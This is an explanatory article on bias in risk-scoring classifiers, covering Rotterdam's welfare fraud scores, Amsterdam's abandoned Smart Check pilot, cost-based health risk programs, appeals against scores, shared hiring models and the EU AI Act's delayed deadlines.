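The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old woman whom the city investigated in 2021 because of her score. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. Investigators took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

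Ceelie later entered her details into a reconstruction of the model. It began with a score of 0.348 for an average person. Having no plan to find work raised the score to 0.417, and 20 years in the same home lowered it to 0.389. Living outside the centre raised it above 0.4 again, and changing "male" to "female" raised it to 0.512. It reached 0.643 after she added her other details, including an adult son and a divorce, although none of these facts was an offence.

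Imane, a mother of three whom the system also ranked as high-risk, lost her benefits for a month in 2019. She borrowed food from neighbours and asked her 16-year-old son to get a job. Two years later, a few weeks after she had abdominal surgery, investigators suspended her benefits again until she sent them different bank statements.

The scores were only part of a harsh system. Rotterdam used them to choose at most a third of the people it investigated each year. The city issued 2,400 penalties in 2019 and 749 in 2021, and it has since relaxed its rules on gifts from family and friends. It changed the scoring inputs four times without removing the bias, then suspended the scoring in 2021 after critical audits. By 2023 it was randomly choosing people to investigate.

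### Older ideas about mothers and migrants

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that officials could have spotted the problem before launch by reading the list of inputs. It traces those inputs to the history of Dutch welfare. Early welfare rules assumed a male breadwinner, and officials scrutinized mothers who had none. From the 1970s, policy increasingly tied support to efforts to find work, and politicians portrayed people who couldn't comply as possible cheats. In the same decade, publicly funded research on Surinamese and Antillean families linked Black kinship and single motherhood with reliance on welfare.

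The city published how much the model relied on each input, on a scale where age scored 100. The length of a person's current relationship scored 12.4, a mother's age when she first gave birth 11.2, the number of children 10.9, and being a woman 9.9. In 2021 the city removed sex and several language inputs but kept the other three. The list contained almost nothing about conduct, and nothing about how much money people had received or whether they were entitled to it.

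This is good evidence that officials could have foreseen trouble, but they couldn't have learned from the list who would score higher. An importance figure measures how much a model relies on an input, not whether the input raises or lowers the score. Only an experiment like Lighthouse's could show that. The history is more convincing as an explanation of why a welfare office had a mother's age at first birth on file, and perhaps of whom its investigators had suspected in the past.

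### Amsterdam tries to build a fair version

In 2019, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a more careful system for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had made that choice until then. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used only 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out age, sex and nationality, and avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Applications that the model scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

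The developers also had to decide what "fair" meant. The table shows four ways to measure the first model's errors, based on figures the city gave Lighthouse Reports. "Blameless" applicants are those whose applications didn't need investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
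| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. As with COMPAS, both can be true, because the groups differed in how often the city's staff judged that an application needed investigation. The figures imply rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

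To close the gap, the developers gave less weight in training to past non-Western applicants with a problem in their application, and more weight to those without one. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests on earlier applications, the gap nearly disappeared. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding problems. Its errors had also changed direction, now affecting Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

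The threshold explains some of the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, the model might wrongly flag 98 men and 120 women. A gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in nine even if the model treated the sexes alike.

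Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, saying he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

A committee of welfare recipients and advocates, the Participation Council, had wanted the city to stop in March 2022. The council had already persuaded the developers to drop age as an input, but it also thought scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equalizing errors between groups could not have addressed that objection.

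### When health costs stand in for illness

In both cities, the models learned from cases that staff had judged, but a classifier can also put people at a disadvantage when no annotator has judged anyone. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with the same medical needs, as *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains. The program predicted future medical costs, which tend to be higher for white patients than for equally sick Black patients because white patients have better access to care.

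Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $10,000 next year. The other has poor insurance, puts off appointments and will cost $6,000. If a program offers help to everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000, only the first patient gets it, even if both predictions are perfect. Whoever chose the target made a value judgement by treating spending as a measure of need. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that developers who predict costs assume that helping people with future health needs will limit future spending. A hospital could defend this target if it mainly wanted to save money, but not if it wanted to find the sickest patients.

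Later research suggests the problem isn't limited to one program. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar pattern in a national survey, where Black people were typically much sicker than white people at the same level of predicted risk. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that the errors from using costs to measure need also depend on whether a patient is already in the extra-care programme. Closer supervision may lead to more treatment, so a developer could mistake the extra help for greater need.

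*Risk Scores* offers a partial remedy for developers who have only cost data, which is to leave out some inputs. This can make a tool both fairer and more accurate about need, because an input that mainly reflects how easily someone can see a doctor helps predict spending but reveals little about illness. Predicting illness directly would be better, although medical records also miss conditions that nobody has diagnosed.

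### Human officials as the alternative

The best argument for classifiers starts from the fact that people make biased decisions too. While developing Smart Check, Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors, which few governments do before introducing such a system. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that this was also a decision to use a biased process.

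Officials can be intrusive without any software. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour, who worked at the office, secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court. More recently, a Rotterdam man whom WIRED calls Oran spent three years fighting a fraud accusation before clearing his name and recovering €6,000. Officials had investigated him as part of a check on single men, not because of his score.

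A stored model is much easier to test than an official, as the St George's case showed. Nobody can give a caseworker the same 12,707 files twice, changing only the sex, and expect honest reactions the second time. A correction to a model also applies to everyone it scores afterwards, whereas officials may ignore their training or interpret it differently.

However, these advantages depend on somebody testing the model and knowing how to correct it. Rotterdam's code included a test for over-represented groups that the city never ran, though it says it ran similar ones. Amsterdam tested its model thoroughly and corrected one bias, but still dropped the system. Rotterdam's auditors also criticized the city for not checking whether its algorithms were better than the procedures they replaced. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether the scores made investigations more or less fair.

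Choosing people at random is another alternative. Based on the earlier figures, Rotterdam would find about 105 fewer violations per 1,000 investigations, but every recipient would have the same chance of being investigated. The results would also show how common violations are in each group, which data from tips and risk scores can't reliably show.

### Arguing with a score

Someone accused of hiding income can produce bank statements. A risk score is harder to dispute because it isn't an accusation of anything in particular. Ceelie could have corrected a wrong date of birth, but every detail she entered was true. To challenge her score of 0.643, she would have had to show that the model wrongly linked those details with fraud, which would have required data about thousands of other people.

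Rotterdam's welfare recipients could in theory ask for their data, score and rank. But auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, so many would not have known to ask. One recipient, Oran, waited five months for his scores. He learned that his postcode, his history of depression and social workers' assessments had helped put him in the riskiest 15%. Even someone with the whole model would have struggled to explain a score simply, because changing one answer can send a person down a different branch of the model, with different questions.

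Amsterdam chose a type of model whose scores are easier to explain, which would help an applicant find mistakes in the file. But an applicant who learns that having several addresses raised their score still can't easily show that it shouldn't have. An appeal also usually comes after the investigation, when the applicant has already been through interviews and perhaps weeks without money. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

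People may achieve more by contesting a classifier's design than by contesting individual scores. When the Participation Council got age removed, the change affected every applicant, including those who would never have appealed. But the council's advice wasn't binding, and the city went ahead with the pilot against its wishes.

### When many institutions use the same model

A wrong rejection does more harm if the person has no alternative. Suppose 10,000 suitable people apply for jobs at the same five companies, and each company's model wrongly rejects 10% of them. The companies might use five models whose errors are independent, or they might all use the same model.

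| | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections at each company | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable people rejected at least once | about 4,100 | 1,000 |
| Suitable people rejected by all five | probably none | 1,000 |

Both cases produce 5,000 wrong rejections in total, and no company would notice a difference in its own results. With independent models, many people are wrongly rejected at least once but almost everyone still has a chance of a job, whereas a shared model leaves 1,000 suitable people with no chance at any of the five companies. Most people need only one job, so the shared model seems much worse, although 3,100 others avoid a rejection.

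Real errors are never fully independent. Human recruiters often share prejudices, so some people faced repeated rejection long before companies used software. Buying models from different suppliers may not help much, since language models from several companies share a bias against African American English. But when companies share a model, one correction helps applicants at all of them. Companies could also interview a few rejected applicants at random, which would give some of them a chance at the job and show how often the model was wrong.

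Governments could create the same problem. Accenture promoted Rotterdam's system as an example to other cities. If they had all adopted the same model, someone like Ceelie could have moved to another city and still had a high score.

### When the EU's rules will apply

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems that address problems such as bias, poor accuracy and lack of transparency. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

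- **2 December 2027** for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, these include employment, education and access to essential services. Welfare models like Rotterdam's would probably fall in this group.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The amended law also allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Without data on ethnicity, a city can't directly check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently.

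Systems already in use before these dates get more time. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if their design changes significantly. A private employer that keeps using an older system without significant changes has no deadline.
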